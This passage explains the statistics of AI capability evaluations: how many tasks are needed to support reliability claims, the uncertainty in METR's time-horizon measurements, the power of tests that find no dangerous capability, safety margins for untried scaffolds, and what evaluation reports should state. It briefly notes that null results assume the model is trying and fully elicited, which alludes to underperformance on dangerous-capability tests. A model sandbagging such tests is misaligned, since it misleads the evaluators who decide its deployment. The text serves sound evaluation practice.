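Proving high reliability takes many tasks. To support a claim of at least 99% success with 95% confidence, the airline needs 299 randomly chosen requests with no failures. METR (2026) gives a similar figure for a time horizon at 99% success, about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. The share of those tasks that are faulty must be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

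### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test also stops being informative when the best models solve nearly everything in it. METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail so that it can fit the curve behind its time horizons. Its January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 took a person at least 8 hours and only 5 took 16 hours or more.

METR ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. That gives about 40 runs on the longest tasks, but there are only five of those tasks. Even if a model solved all five in every run, its true success rate across tasks of that length could be as low as 55% (again with one-sided 95% confidence).

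The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that task suite. Estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March 2026 note, METR found that reasonable alternative shapes lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

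In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that such a suite looks exhausted only because METR asks for 50% success, and that it leaves plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He is right that models take longer to reach the ceiling under a higher standard, and the airline would want a higher standard. But measuring against it also takes more tasks, and the long tasks were already scarce.

Equal steps on the time scale may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks of 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

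METR updated its tests in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. Such tasks give models more room to fail, but their scores depend on human judgement as well as on the model.

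### Decisions near a threshold

How much uncertainty an evaluator can accept depends on how much harm each mistake would do. The institute could mistakenly restrict a safe model or clear a dangerous one. If clearing a dangerous model does 19 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, restriction has the lower expected harm whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 20. The airline's mistakes do less harm and are easier to undo. If its best estimate of the cost of the agent's errors is slightly below the $7.10 limit, the airline can give the agent a small share of requests and keep measuring.

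A cautious rule for the institute is to clear the model only if the upper end of the interval is below the threshold. With a threshold of 6.7%, this requires the 44 straight failures calculated earlier, or at most one success in a planned test of 69 runs. The institute might also add a safety margin for methods its evaluators didn't try. If a better scaffold could double the success rate, the test has to rule out a rate of 3.3% instead, which takes about 88 straight failures.

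Failing to find an ability is evidence that a model lacks it only if the test would probably have detected the ability if the model had it. Statisticians call the probability of detection the test's power. Ten runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one success from a model that succeeds 30% of the time, but less than a 30% chance from one that succeeds 3.3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability, that the model is trying and that the scorer recognises success. If the scaffold drops information the model needs, another thousand runs won't correct the error.

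Even 88 failures on The Last Ones would support a claim about only that one network. A statistical claim about mid-sized companies would need dozens of networks drawn from such companies, so the institute has to limit its claim to the network it tested.

### What a report must state

Princeton University's comment to NIST recommends reporting how results vary between runs of each task and how severe the failures are, and warns against presenting a single run as proof of a reliable capability. Together with the requirements above, a reader needs:

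- the claim, the population of tasks it covers and how the evaluator chose the sample;
- the exact model version, its set-up and limits, and the effort spent on drawing out ability;
- the number of tasks, the runs per task, and any runs left out, with reasons;
- the score with its interval, the method behind the interval, and whether it applies to these tasks or to similar ones;
- results for each task, and the worst failures;
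- the scorer's known errors and the treatment of runs that broke the rules;
- the stopping rule and decision threshold, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them;
- for a null result, the lowest success rate that the test had a good chance of detecting.

For the airline, the central result might read: "The agent succeeded in 60% of runs on 50 requests drawn at random from last year's chats, with four runs of each. The 95% interval for similar requests is 48% to 72%. The agent handled 23 of the 50 requests correctly in all four runs and 13 in none."
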